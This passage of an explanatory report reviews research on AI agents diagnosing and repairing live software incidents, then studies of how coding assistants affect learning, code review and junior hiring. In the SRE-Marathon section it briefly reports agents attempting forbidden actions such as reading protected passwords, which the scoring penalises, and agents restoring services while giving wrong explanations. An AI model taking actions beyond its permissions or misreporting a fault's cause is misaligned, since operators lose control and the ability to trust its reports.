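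Results on one of the two collections may overstate how much an agent can learn from experience. Bi and colleagues point out that its makers planted faults in only five services per system, so an agent that has learned which five can guess right a fifth of the time without looking at any telemetry. Real systems also have weak points, but few are so predictable. It is therefore reassuring that OpsHarness raised average accuracy from 24% to 74% on production data with 88 confirmed anomalies from a large cloud company.

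OpsHarness still depends on people who can judge its answers. In one incident at the company, database lookups kept failing, and OpsHarness listed three possible causes. An engineer checked them in order, rejected the first two and confirmed the third, a fault in how the database synchronized its records. When the same failure came back the next day, OpsHarness put that cause first and finished in under two minutes. If a newcomer had accepted the first suggestion, OpsHarness would have learned the wrong cause.

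### When stored experience makes an agent worse

An earlier experiment with stored experience had the opposite result. Lindenbauer, Groh and Schütze (2025), in *From Knowledge to Noise*, gave an agent called CTIM-Rover lessons that a model had drawn from 236 successful repairs. The task was to fix bugs from SWE-bench Verified, so it involved public code and no running system. The agent used GPT-4o and received all the lessons at the start of every task. It repaired 19 of 45 test bugs (42%) without stored experience, 14 (31%) with the lessons, and 18 (40%) with both the lessons and an example of a similar past repair. The number of repairs therefore fell by much only when the agent had the lessons alone.

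Lindenbauer and colleagues looked closely at two of the bugs. In the first case, one of the lessons about Django, a framework for building websites, advised keeping a certain value "clean". The agent examined a function named clean and never looked properly at the one that needed repair. When the researchers deleted that lesson, the agent fixed the bug. In the second, the bug report named a setting written in capital letters, but the agent didn't search for it. None of the lessons mentioned anything in capitals, so the researchers added the line "GRANDMA LIKES PASTA", and the agent then solved the problem. A single successful rerun could be luck, but both cases suggest that the lessons' wording influenced the agent regardless of its meaning.

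Models newer than GPT-4o may be harder to distract, but the form in which an agent receives past experience still matters. In *A Self-Defining Operator for Distributed Applications*, Li, Anderson and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 through the same series of 200 incidents four times, with a different kind of memory each time.

| What the agent could consult | Cause identified | Identified and fixed |
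|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.3% | 62.7% |
| Five past incidents with similar symptoms | 65.3% | 59.4% |
| Summaries of all past incidents, to choose from | 43.4% | 31.8% |
| Playbooks written after each incident | 75.3% | 65.4% |

Giving the agent full records of past incidents made its diagnoses worse, and letting it choose among the records was much worse than giving it five records. Once an early record seemed relevant, the agent tended to keep pursuing that incident's cause even after the evidence pointed to a different one. Similar symptoms can also have different causes.

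After an incident, the agent writes a playbook for recognizing and repairing that kind of fault. The playbook leaves out most details of the incident and uses placeholders instead of the names of particular programs. The agent also writes a small program, called a detector, that checks for the fault automatically. For example, one detector finds any program that refers to a missing configuration file and points to the matching playbook. The agent has to confirm that the file is missing before it acts.

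Playbooks improved diagnosis by only three percentage points, or about six incidents in 200, which could be chance. The gain in speed is clearer, since the agent resolved recurring faults in 52% less time. But Li and colleagues generated the incidents by varying and combining a fixed set of faults, so the agent had more repetition to learn from than it would in most real systems.

Huang and colleagues found that lessons from past incidents can also make diagnosis worse if they aren't tested on separate incidents. After 12 rounds of learning, OpsHarness, which includes this test, diagnosed 83% of incidents correctly. A version that learned nothing diagnosed 43% correctly, and a version that learned without the test diagnosed 33%. In one round, after several network faults, the version without the test started giving network problems more weight. This improved its results on those incidents,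 but it then attributed processor and memory faults to the network, even though it had previously diagnosed them correctly.

A smaller result supports the same conclusion as the playbooks. *OpsMem* (2026) describes an agent that adds only confirmed lessons to its memory. Over 120 incidents, it made nine more exact diagnoses than a version with a fixed memory, five of them in the last 30 incidents. One of the paper's real cases, from Huawei, resembles the online shop's. The agent suspected either an overloaded database or connections that were occupied but idle. Its checks weakened the first explanation and supported the second, and the fault was in the connection pool.

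### Fixed steps and added facts

Flow-of-Action and OpsHarness both give a model knowledge about diagnosis, but only OpsHarness benefits. The two systems use the knowledge differently. Flow-of-Action's procedure decided which data the model would see, so a procedure without a log step hid the logs. OpsHarness's rule about session counts hides no data. An agent that has read it can still query the database, and will interpret the result better.

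The two studies also agree where they overlap. Huang and colleagues tested two of the same published agents, RCA-Agent and mABC, and found that on average both did worse than Codex or Claude Code with no help. Bi and colleagues still suggest offering the model diagnostic procedures as optional guidance, which is close to what OpsHarness does.

Even optional guidance can narrow an investigation, as the lesson about keeping a value "clean" did. In these experiments, experience helped when it was short, when the agent saw it only where it seemed to apply, and when it had been tested first. CTIM-Rover's lessons met only the first condition. The same conditions probably apply to guidance that people write for each other. At Microsoft, recovery was faster when engineers had the right troubleshooting guide, and Li and colleagues cite a report from Google that a good playbook makes repairs about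 three times as fast. An engineer can set aside a guide that doesn't fit more easily than an agent can.

These results support the view, which Edward Yang and Beckett hold in different forms, that the main thing models lack is context that someone could give them. OpsHarness learned written rules and short descriptions of useful tools, which together raised its score by more than 17 points. It still got 41% of the test cases wrong. Most of those were kinds of fault it hadn't seen before. In the rest, the telemetry was too tangled to show a pattern, and human operators also failed to diagnose more than three quarters of a sample of these cases. These tests therefore show little sign of expert knowledge that nobody could have written down.

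### Repairing one incident at a time

Identifying the cause of a failure does not restore the service, so *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on live systems that they can inspect and change. (SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping services running.) The benchmark has 90 problems, and an agent must both explain each failure and fix it. A model checks the explanation against nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether it names the component where the failure started rather than one that was only affected by it. The model's verdicts agreed with a human expert's on 95% of a sample of 100.

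Some of the problems are hard because nothing has crashed. In one, a program waits only 50 milliseconds for an answer and then tries again, up to 30 times. Under heavy traffic, a brief shortage of processor time makes all its requests time out and repeat at once. The repeated requests keep the system overloaded long after the shortage ends, so an agent that looks for something currently broken will find only a busy system.

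Depending on the agent and the model, 38.1% to 72.6% of diagnoses were correct, and 40.4% to 78.5% of repairs worked. The models included Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5, and newer models have since overtaken all three. The agents did well on faults in the applications themselves and much worse on some others, such as hardware or operating system faults. When there were two faults at once, the agents often stopped after finding one.

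An agent can also fix a failure without understanding it. Li and colleagues adapted 200 incidents from this benchmark. The agent without memory fixed 78.2% of them but both diagnosed and fixed only 62.7%. In about one incident in six, the service recovered but the agent's explanation was wrong. The fault may well return if the next engineer relies on that explanation.

### Sixty faults in an hour

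In SREGym, the agent is told that there is an incident and can concentrate on it. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) puts agents in charge of a live system for a nominal 90 minutes. About 60 faults arrive during the first hour, at an increasing rate, and around six are active at a time. The agent isn't told about them and sees only a growing list of alerts, many of which could belong to more than one fault. Some faults come from new code that has passed its tests.

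An agent can earn credit for each fault in three stages. It correlates the fault if it groups the right alerts into an incident, locates it if it names the exact service and the exact item at fault, and repairs it if its action cures the symptoms while the fault is still active. Each stage is worth a third of a point and counts only if the agent has passed the earlier ones:

score = 100 × (1 − *d*/2) × (total points / number of faults)

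Here *d* is 1 if the agent ever attempts a forbidden action, such as reading protected passwords, and 0 otherwise. Suppose an agent faces 60 faults. It correlates 40, also locates 24 of those, repairs 6 of the 24 and attempts nothing forbidden. It earns (40 + 24 + 6)/3 = 23.3 points, for a score of 100 × 23.3/60 = 38.9. One forbidden attempt would halve that to 19.4. An agent that correlated and located every fault but repaired none would score 66.7, so an agent can get a fairly high score without fixing anything.

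The best of ten methods scored 41.3. These are some of the results with Kimi K2.5, averaged over three applications:

| Method | Correlated | Located | Repaired | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep-agent: fixed rules group the alerts, then one model call | 77.5% | 49.1% | 1.7% | 41.3 |
| Runbook: fixed rules only, no model | 65.8% | 36.4% | 2.4% | 33.5 |
| ReAct: the model chooses every step | 69.4% | 7.9% | 0.6% | 25.4 |
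| Claude Code | 37.9% | 5.0% | 0.0% | 13.4 |
| Codex | 23.1% | 3.9% | 1.1% | 8.1 |

Only Keep-agent took any fault through all three stages. It did so for one fault with Kimi K2.5 and two with GPT-5.6 Luna. A program with no model came second. Some agents left users worse off than if nobody had intervened. One agent, which made a single plan at each turn from a small selection of the telemetry, increased disrupted traffic by half with Kimi K2.5 but reduced it slightly with GPT-5.6 Luna.

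This ranking is almost the reverse of Bi and colleagues' ranking, and the time limits explain much of the difference. The harness calls the agent every two minutes and stops it after 110 seconds. A fault lasts between four and twelve minutes before the benchmark removes it, so the agent gets roughly two to six turns to notice, diagnose and repair it while also handling other faults. Most of the methods that detected many faults took two and a half to three minutes to do so. On the 90 separate cases, Codex took 69 seconds per diagnosis with Luna 6 and 105 with Sol 6.1, so such an agent would spend most of a turn on one of six faults. Fixed rules that group the alerts immediately help a great deal under these conditions, even if they would sometimes mislead an agent with more time.

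The harness also removed part of what makes coding agents good at diagnosis. In the earlier comparison, Codex wrote programs that compared every metric before and during the failure. In SRE-Marathon, Tian and colleagues disabled Codex's command line and gave it only the benchmark's own tools.

The researchers tested only Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, which they chose because both are cheap to run. They say that neither is the most capable model available. A stronger model might well need fewer steps, as Sol 6.1 did in the comparison on RCAtlas. The best score, 41.3, therefore came from an inexpensive model under severe time pressure. Engineers seldom face 60 new faults in an hour, as the models did, and real faults don't disappear after twelve minutes.

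Two runs with the same type of fault show how experience of past incidents might help. In both, a service was trying to start a version of its software that didn't exist, and the remedy was to go back to the previous version. Keep-agent did this within about three minutes, and the service recovered. Claude Code also found the affected service, but it first tried two settings changes that had no effect and a third repair that the safety rules blocked. It reached the right remedy two minutes before the fault was due to end, which was too late for it to work. With a playbook from an earlier incident of this kind, Claude Code could have tried the right remedy first.

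ReAct with Kimi K2.5 repaired far more faults under a lighter load. Tian and colleagues also gave it shorter runs in which faults stayed until the agent fixed them. It repaired half the faults in runs with five and 18% in runs with ten, compared with 0.6% in the full runs. The shorter runs differed in other ways too, so they don't isolate the effect of the load. In the runs with five faults, the agent located only a fifth of them, so it repaired at least 30% without a diagnosis that the benchmark accepted. The scoring accepts only exact matches, so some of the rejected diagnoses may have been correct but worded differently. Where the diagnosis was wrong or missing, an engineer would still have to find out what had gone wrong.

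## Whether people who use models still learn to recognize errors

When an agent restores a service but gives the wrong explanation, an engineer has to notice the error. People who worry that software will run short of such engineers assume they learn this skill mainly by finding and fixing faults themselves. Researchers have begun to test that assumption in experiments and to study how closely people check models' code at work.

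### An hour with a new library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 programmers learn Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Trio is for asynchronous programming, in which a program switches to another job whenever the current one has to wait, for instance for a reply over a network. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to write a timer that prints each passing second while other functions run, and then a function that fetches records and handles missing ones.

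All the programmers had instructions and web search. Half of them, chosen at random, also had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o that could see their code and write complete solutions on request. Afterwards, everyone took a 14-question quiz without AI on finding errors, reading code and understanding Trio's main ideas.

The assisted group averaged 50% on the quiz and the unassisted group 67%. The difference in standard deviations was d = 0.738, so if the scores follow a bell curve, a typical unassisted programmer did better than about 77% of the assisted ones. The p-value was 0.010, which means that a gap at least this large would appear in about one such experiment in a hundred if the assistant made no difference. (Shen and Tamkin also give the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points than 17.)

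The assistant did not save a significant amount of time (p = 0.391), partly because some people spent many minutes composing questions. But everyone who had it completed both tasks, while four of the 26 people without it ran out of time.

The groups differed most on the debugging questions and least on code reading. This comparison is weaker evidence than the overall gap, because Shen and Tamkin had not planned it in advance and the 14-question quiz had only a few questions of each kind. If the difference holds up, using the assistant most harmed the skill people would need to check its work.

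### Errors that teach something

Shen and Tamkin think the unassisted group learned more because it ran into more errors and had to resolve them. The typical unassisted programmer ran into three errors, compared with one for the typical assisted programmer. Of the twelve people who finished both tasks without an error, ten had the assistant.

Many of the errors were typing mistakes, from which programmers learn very little. Others came from misunderstanding how asynchronous code works. In Python, a call to an asynchronous function runs only if the programmer writes "await" in front of it. Otherwise, the program continues without doing that work, and Python prints a warning that something "was never awaited". Someone who has traced that warning to its cause will probably recognize it next time, and the quiz tested this idea. Unassisted programmers met many more errors of this sort.

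This agrees with Bainbridge's view of how plant operators learn. But the experiment controlled only who had an assistant, not who encountered errors. The unassisted group also spent more time writing code, which may have helped by itself. However, assisted programmers who retyped the assistant's code took longer than those who pasted it but scored no better on the quiz, which counts against the idea that extra time alone helps. A more direct test would give everyone the same assistant and plant a few instructive errors in the code that half of them receive.

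### Six ways of using an assistant

Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the assisted programmers and sorted 24 of them into six patterns.

| Pattern | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked the assistant again and again to fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |
| Began with questions, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Handed over all the coding from the start | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
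| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Had the assistant write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |

The 12 people in the first three patterns averaged about 33%, and the 12 in the other three averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the unassisted group. These scores are not enough to conclude that an assistant does no harm to people who ask it for explanations, although Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) comes close to this conclusion when it describes the loss as occurring "except when used for explanations rather than delegation".

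The experiment can't support that conclusion, because the programmers chose for themselves how to use the assistant. Someone who already half understands asynchronous code can ask a precise question about it, while someone who is lost may paste in one error message after another. The second person would probably have scored lower without an assistant too. The groups are also tiny, and the one with the highest average had only two people. To find out whether the way people use the assistant matters, researchers would have to assign it at random.

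Still, the comparison suggests first testing whether asking the assistant questions about its code raises scores. The people who scored 86% began in much the same way as those who scored 39%, by having the assistant write the code. The higher-scoring group then asked it questions until they understood the code, which took about four and a half minutes longer. If this step caused most of the difference in scores, companies could spare the time.

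### What one session can't measure

More than half of the programmers had at least seven years' experience, and only four had three years or less. The quiz therefore measured whether people who could already program learned one technology. It provides little evidence about how beginners learn general debugging methods, and none about system-specific knowledge.

The conditions also encouraged people to let the model do the work. Shen and Tamkin told everyone to finish as fast as they could and paid them a flat fee, and nobody would need Trio the next day. The quiz came straight afterwards, so it didn't measure whether the gap would last. An assisted programmer might catch up the first time a Trio program failed at work, if they fixed it themselves instead of handing it to a model.

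The assistant worked through a chat window and was not a coding agent. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning more because they leave people less to do. That seems likely for people who look only at the result. But people who follow an agent's work may see it run into errors and fix them, which they would not see if a chat assistant gave them correct code.

An earlier trial with 20 people found a larger gap in quiz scores, so the result is probably not due to chance in one group. Shen did the work on an Anthropic fellowship and Tamkin works at Anthropic, which sells a coding assistant and so has little commercial reason to want this finding.

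The first trials failed because many people in the group without AI used it anyway. In the first trial 35% of them did, and in the next about a quarter did despite explicit warnings. Some companies at Thoughtworks' retreat in Switzerland had started giving junior programmers exercises to do without AI, and they may have the same problem.

### What students remembered two days later

Bergh and Vassar (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, studied actual beginners. At the University of New South Wales, 55 computer science students wrote three short functions in C. Some could use ChatGPT-4.5, and the others could use Google with its AI features switched off. All then answered ten questions about the work from memory, and answered the same questions again 48 hours later.

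| | With ChatGPT | With Google |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the programming tasks | 89% | 69% |
| Recall straight afterwards | 41% | 53% |
| Recall after 48 hours | 39% | 52% |
| Average time on the tasks | 16 min | 24 min |

The gap in recall was about the same on both occasions, so the assisted students forgot no faster than the others but had taken in less to begin with. Right after the tasks, 48% of them could accurately write down a line of the code they had submitted, compared with 85% of the students who had used Google.

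Remembering code is different from recognizing an error in it. An experienced programmer may forget a line within minutes and still see what is wrong with it the next day. Some of the questions were about details of the student's own solution, which gave an advantage to students who had written it themselves. The unassisted students also spent 50% more time on the material, and Bergh and Vassar say they can't separate the effect of extra time from that of deeper engagement. The assisted students also differed greatly in how they used ChatGPT. Fifteen of the 29 pasted in the task and accepted the answer, while the other 14 wrote code themselves and used ChatGPT only to check or debug it.

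Other results are less discouraging. Bergh and Vassar cite an earlier experiment in which beginners learning Python did better on their tasks with AI and showed no significant loss of retention, either immediately or a week later, and another study in which students with ChatGPT scored higher than a control group on computational thinking. A meta-analysis found that AI helped students work faster and score higher on tasks, but found no significant advantage in what they learned. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), which maps studies of this kind, calls that outcome "performance up, learning flat". A small experiment can easily miss a modest loss, so these results may differ less from the Sydney one than they appear to.

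Larger comparisons are harder to interpret. Zhang (2026), in *Using AI could reduce exam scores by a fifth*, reports that among 26,000 Chinese students, those who used AI for homework did about 20% worse in exams. But struggling students may be more likely to use such tools, and the study was not about programming. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* describes a pilot in which students scored far higher on assignments with AI available than in supervised exams without it, but also notes that exams differ from assignments in format, stakes and timing.

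Tools built for teaching might do better than an assistant that supplies the answer. ChatGPT and Claude Code already offer learning modes, which Russinovich and Hanselman recommend, but neither experiment tested one. The closest case was one student in Sydney who told ChatGPT to reply only with questions and hints. The conversation kept returning to the same points, and the student ran out of time before finishing the second task. One student's experience with an ordinary chatbot is poor evidence against a tool designed for teaching, but it does show why a learner with a deadline might give up and ask for the code.

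### Three bugs and no error message

Neither experiment asked people to debug a program that someone else had written. *From Junior to Senior* (Feng, Yun and Wang, 2026) did, using a task that experienced engineers had chosen. Five senior engineers broke problems from their own work into steps and said which steps needed judgment. The researchers turned these into possible tasks, and the seniors rated how well each would demonstrate tacit knowledge.

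The winning task was a web application for administrators that hangs without showing any error. It was written with React, a widely used library for building web pages, and contained three bugs:

- A service worker, which is a script that handles requests between a page and the network, sent some requests to the wrong place when the address included search terms.
- One piece of code that React runs after updating a page was nested inside another, and the page redrew itself endlessly.
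- The program used the wrong method to move between pages, which produced duplicate loading pages.

Ten junior engineers with at most a year in the job had 30 minutes to fix the application with Cursor's coding agent. Five fixed all three bugs, taking 13 to 26 minutes. Three fixed two bugs, one fixed one, and one fixed none. Feng and colleagues had picked this task partly because finding the problem takes intuition and careful observation, which they called "skills that AI cannot easily replicate". The agent, from the summer of 2025, evidently supplied enough of those skills for half of the group to fix every bug.

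The engineer who fixed nothing didn't know JavaScript well and mostly asked the agent about concepts. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, people who used AI this way learned a lot and finished on time, but their tasks were short and came with instructions. On a harder task, the habits that help someone learn may be too slow for the deadline. Four of the ten juniors said that with a lot more time they would not have used AI.

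The juniors didn't think they had learned much about the program. Half of them rated their understanding of its code at 2 out of 5, and nobody chose 5. One finished after seven minutes with a bug still in place and, when praised for speed, said that "Cursor did the work". The group's average confidence in coding without AI fell from 3.9 to 3.3 out of 5 during the session.

### What the seniors noticed

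Five other senior engineers then reviewed the records. Each looked at two juniors' code, their prompts and a short account of the bugs, for 12 minutes per junior. They found problems even where the application now worked. Of the five juniors who had fixed everything, four had left something for a senior to correct:

- One repair included changes that had nothing to do with the bugs, which the junior should have caught by reading the agent's edits line by line.
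- Another did not follow good practice, and the senior thought that one of the agent's answers to this junior had not been logically sound.
- Two juniors had added no tests to show that their repairs worked.

One senior also said that if the agent fixes how a program moves between pages, the engineer should make the same fix everywhere else the program does this.

The seniors also criticized how the juniors had searched. One junior had kept sending new prompts without reading the replies, and the fault was still there after the fifth attempt. A senior called this a "prompting spiral". Two of Vessey's novices worked similarly. Another senior advised asking the agent for the typical causes of such a fault before asking for a solution, to keep several possibilities open. Three of the five seniors wanted juniors to use logs, debuggers and text search alongside the agent.

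The seniors had chosen the task as a test of tacit knowledge, yet their colleagues put most of what they noticed into words within 12 minutes. In Collins's terms, this is relational knowledge. A junior could learn much of it from such a review, and a team could write some of it into an agent's instructions. Feng and colleagues suggest making these reviews routine by having juniors submit two or three important prompts with their code and explain their approach in a few sentences. They haven't tested the idea, and one of the seniors disliked it, comparing it to questioning someone's use of Stack Overflow.

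The seniors had an easier job than the juniors because the researchers had told them about all three bugs beforehand. No seniors attempted the task themselves, and every junior who attempted it used an agent. The records still show that an engineer can get an application working again and miss things that an experienced reviewer sees quickly. They don't establish that AI kept these ten juniors from learning, because first-year engineers also overlooked tests and made careless changes before coding agents existed.

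### A company that doubled its output

Getting such a review depends on experienced people having time for it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that sells customer-support software. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the pull requests each engineer completed. By April 2026, active developers were opening an average of 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025, and the company labelled about 90% of them as written by AI. He, Agarwal and colleagues attribute a rise of about 1.5 times to developers' own use of AI tools, but can't say how much of the rest was due to AI.

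The amount of code grew much faster than the number of reviewers, so each reviewer had twice as many pull requests to handle.

| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests in the whole company | 100 (index) | 310 |
| Share reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |

Based on the first two rows combined, the number of pull requests that no other person reviewed grew roughly ninefold.

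The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout the period, while the number approved without comment roughly doubled. A much smaller share of the company's code therefore received comments from colleagues, which are one of the main ways juniors find out what they missed.

Despite all this, the share of the company's pull requests that were reverts fell slightly. A revert cancels an earlier pull request, usually because the earlier one caused trouble.

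### What a revert rate leaves out

If the new code had often crashed the service on the day it went live, engineers would have reverted it, and the revert rate would have risen sharply. He and colleagues conclude only that quality did not suddenly drop.

The number of faults can grow even when the revert rate is steady or falling. Suppose a company completes 1,000 pull requests in a month and 20 of them are reverts, or 2%. If it later completes 2,000 in a month and 30 are reverts, the rate has fallen to 1.5%, but users have encountered 50% more faults. Similarly, AI use raised the number of reverts per developer by about 1.4 times, while pull requests of all kinds rose by 1.8 times, according to estimates by He and colleagues. Rapid growth also lowers the rate temporarily, because some of a month's reverts undo changes from earlier months, when there were fewer changes to undo.

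Engineers don't revert most faults. They often repair them with another change, especially if newer code already depends on the faulty part. Bug fixes per developer rose by 2.6 times, more than any other kind of work, but the records don't show whether these repaired old faults or new ones. He and colleagues looked for signs of new faults. Within a week of completing a pull request labelled as AI-written, its author was about five percentage points more likely than otherwise to open a bug fix in the same part of the company's code. The author was also about five points more likely to open a new feature, so these authors seem to have been busier in general. That is mildly reassuring, although the method misses any fault that a colleague repaired or that took longer than two weeks to appear.

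The revert rate would also miss a bad repair at the online shop, because nobody would revert a longer time limit or a larger connection pool while the alarms stayed silent. An unrecognized fault can't raise the rate, so the rate is least informative about failures to recognize errors, which are what matter here.

The rate also doesn't show why quality held up, if it did. The AI-written code may have been as good as people's, the automated reviewers may have caught what people used to catch, or human reviewers may never have caught much. The last is possible because nobody at Thoughtworks' retreat in Switzerland could cite figures on how much human reviewers catch. The rate would be equally steady in all three cases, but only in the third would the company have lost little by reviewing less.

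### Reviewers who ask a model

Human review has also declined elsewhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public code from 224 organizations that develop AI. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, and typically about eight percentage points fewer of those that did. By June 2026, reviewers wrote 36% as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted code as they had on code in early 2024. They wrote 46% as many on the remaining code, so comments also declined on changes with no known AI use. Some of the decline may only reflect longer changes, since a reviewer with one objection writes one comment regardless of the change's length.

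*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) finds no recorded review for 61% of agent-written pull requests in popular open-source projects, though maintainers may have read some of them without leaving a trace. People who do review AI-written code seem to take it seriously. At the company with the output target, AI-written pull requests received about 9% more human comments than others of similar size and took about 20% longer to get from the first review to completion. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-generated code than with human-written code.

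Reviewers increasingly use models for this work as well. In a survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of developers used AI to understand a pull request or guide their review of it, and 89% checked whether AI-posted comments were valid. Some of the 79% may have asked a model what a change did and then decided for themselves whether it was right, much like the programmers who asked Shen and Tamkin's assistant for explanations. Others may have asked only whether to approve the change, which leaves the judgment to the model.

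A company could measure its reviewers' judgment by planting known faults in a few pull requests, much as researchers do to train models. It could remove any missed faults before the code reached customers. Counting how many faults each reviewer caught, with and without a model's help, would show whether people who learned to program with agents can recognize an error when nobody has told them there is one.

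## Whether fewer people are gaining debugging experience

Most programmers learn to debug at work, so the number of beginners companies employ limits how many people can gain that experience. Economists have counted these beginners using payroll records, online résumés and household surveys. These counts can show whether fewer people are starting out, but not whether those who do still get to find and fix bugs themselves.

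### Young workers on company payrolls

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) based *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* on anonymous monthly records from ADP, which runs payrolls for employers of more than 26 million Americans. They followed firms that appeared in the records every month from January 2021 to June 2026. These firms employed between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers. The economists sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could plausibly help with or take over. The most exposed group includes software developers, accountants and customer service staff.

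Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew about 10% in the other three. If the exposed jobs had grown at the same rate as the others, every 100 of them would have become 110 instead of 89. Because 89 is 19% less than 110, Brynjolfsson and colleagues say that employment is 19% below where it would have been. The shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Only about half of it is lost jobs, and the rest is growth that didn't happen. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

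Companies did this by hiring fewer young people, not by dismissing more. The share of young workers who left their employer fell at least as much in the most exposed jobs as in the least exposed. This matters for debugging because people who are never hired miss out on experience that someone who lost the job after three years would still have.

The newest payroll figures for software developers come from a Stanford Digital Economy Lab dashboard last updated on October 21, 2026. Since ChatGPT's release, employment has fallen sharply among developers aged 22 to 25, fallen slightly in the next-youngest groups, and grown among older developers. Employers in the sample therefore have more experienced developers than before and fewer people training to replace them.

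Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and don't claim that AI caused the gap. Their best evidence about the cause comes from Anthropic's data on whether people in each occupation mostly hand whole tasks to Claude or work through them with its help. Young workers' employment fared worse in occupations where handing over tasks was more common, and this association was weaker for older workers. There was no such association where people more often used Claude as a helper. This is what one would expect if AI were replacing beginners' work, but occupations whose tasks are easy to hand over may have other things in common that explain the pattern.

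They also rated how much each occupation relies on tacit knowledge, using measures such as required experience and on-the-job training. Occupations that rely on it more added mid-career and senior workers faster, even after the researchers adjusted for education. This measure is crude, because years of experience can also teach much that people can put into words.

### Companies that advertised for AI specialists

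*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025; updated May 2026) compares companies instead of occupations. It uses LinkedIn résumés and job advertisements from about 281,000 US firms between 2015 and 2025, and a data company's classification of each job as junior or senior. A firm counts as an adopter if it has advertised for someone to build generative AI into its own work. By March 2025, 10,433 firms had done so, less than 4% of the total, but they had about 16% of the jobs.

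Junior employment followed similar trends at adopters and other firms until the end of 2022. It then fell at adopters relative to the others, by about 9% after six quarters. As in the payroll study, the main cause was slower hiring. Senior employment had been growing faster at adopters since 2015 and continued to do so.

Adopters are larger than other firms and may differ from them in other ways, so Hosseini and Lichtinger also compared juniors with seniors inside each firm. For example, if junior jobs at an adopter fall by 5% while senior jobs grow by 6%, the difference is −11 points. If junior jobs at a similar firm that hasn't adopted AI grow by 1% and senior jobs by 3%, the difference is −2 points. The estimated effect would then be −11 − (−2) = −9 points. A bad year for the whole firm doesn't affect this figure, because it would reduce both kinds of jobs. The actual estimate, which also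 allowed for changes that affected all juniors in an industry, was again about 9%.

Another comparison measures time from when each firm first advertised for an AI specialist. Junior employment at these firms did not differ significantly from that at other firms in the eight quarters before the advertisement, but was 8% lower eight quarters after it. Tasks that AI can do also became rarer in these firms' advertisements for juniors, but not in those for seniors. Hosseini and Lichtinger give debugging code as an example of the routine work juniors often start with.

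This is better evidence than the payroll study that AI is the cause. It would still be misleading if firms that adopted AI also tended to make some other change that affected only juniors. For example, a new head of engineering might hire an AI specialist and move junior work to another country in the same year.

The timing is also odd, because the decline began in early 2023, when models could do little of a junior developer's job. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms stopped hiring for work they expected AI to take over soon. If that is right, and the firms expected too much of AI, hiring could recover. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab found that, with the fullest set of controls, the payroll decline becomes statistically significant only in 2024, and it thinks the earlier declines probably had other causes.

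### Programmers of all ages

*AI and Coder Employment* (Crane and Soto, 2026), by two US Federal Reserve economists, uses the government's monthly household survey to measure total employment in occupations that require a lot of programming, which employ about 3.7% of American workers. Employment in these occupations grew by about 4.9% a year before ChatGPT and has grown by about 1% a year since.

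Some of this slowdown came from slower growth in the industries that employ many programmers. Crane and Soto therefore calculated how many programmers there would be if each industry had kept the same proportion of them. If an industry with 100 programmers among 1,000 workers grows to 1,100 workers, it would have 110 programmers at the same proportion. If it has only 104, the industry's slow growth can't explain the shortfall of six.

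By this measure, growth has been about three percentage points a year lower than the industries' own growth would predict, which comes to roughly 500,000 jobs over three years. Crane and Soto don't conclude that AI eliminated 500,000 jobs, partly because many of these people will have found other work. Their estimate also depends on which occupations count as programming. When they made the group about a quarter larger or smaller, roughly half of the results lost statistical significance. The study doesn't separate workers by age, so it can't show how many of the missing jobs would have gone to beginners.

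### Interest rates and the pandemic boom

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. The Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research cites two papers in which hiring in AI-exposed occupations began to fall between those dates. Higher rates make it more expensive to fund work that brings in money only years later, as new software often does.

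Interest rates probably contributed to the early decline, but they don't explain the later one well. Rates stopped rising and then fell, while young workers in exposed jobs kept losing ground. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues controlled for how strongly each occupation usually responds to interest rates, their estimate for the most exposed fifth of occupations barely changed, from −17.9 to −17.8 points. That test is limited because the usual responses come from earlier periods and mostly reflect goods-producing jobs. Hosseini and Lichtinger found no sign that unexpected rate changes affected juniors differently at firms that adopted generative AI than at other firms.

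Overhiring during the pandemic also explains part of the decline. US software companies increased their workforce by about 10% a year between early 2020 and October 2022, and by almost nothing afterwards. In the payroll records, young workers in the most exposed occupations gained about 13 points on those in the least exposed by mid-2020. They had lost that gain by November 2022 and have since fallen about 17 points further. If companies had only been correcting for overhiring, the decline should have stopped in late 2022.

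### Taxes, offshoring and schooling

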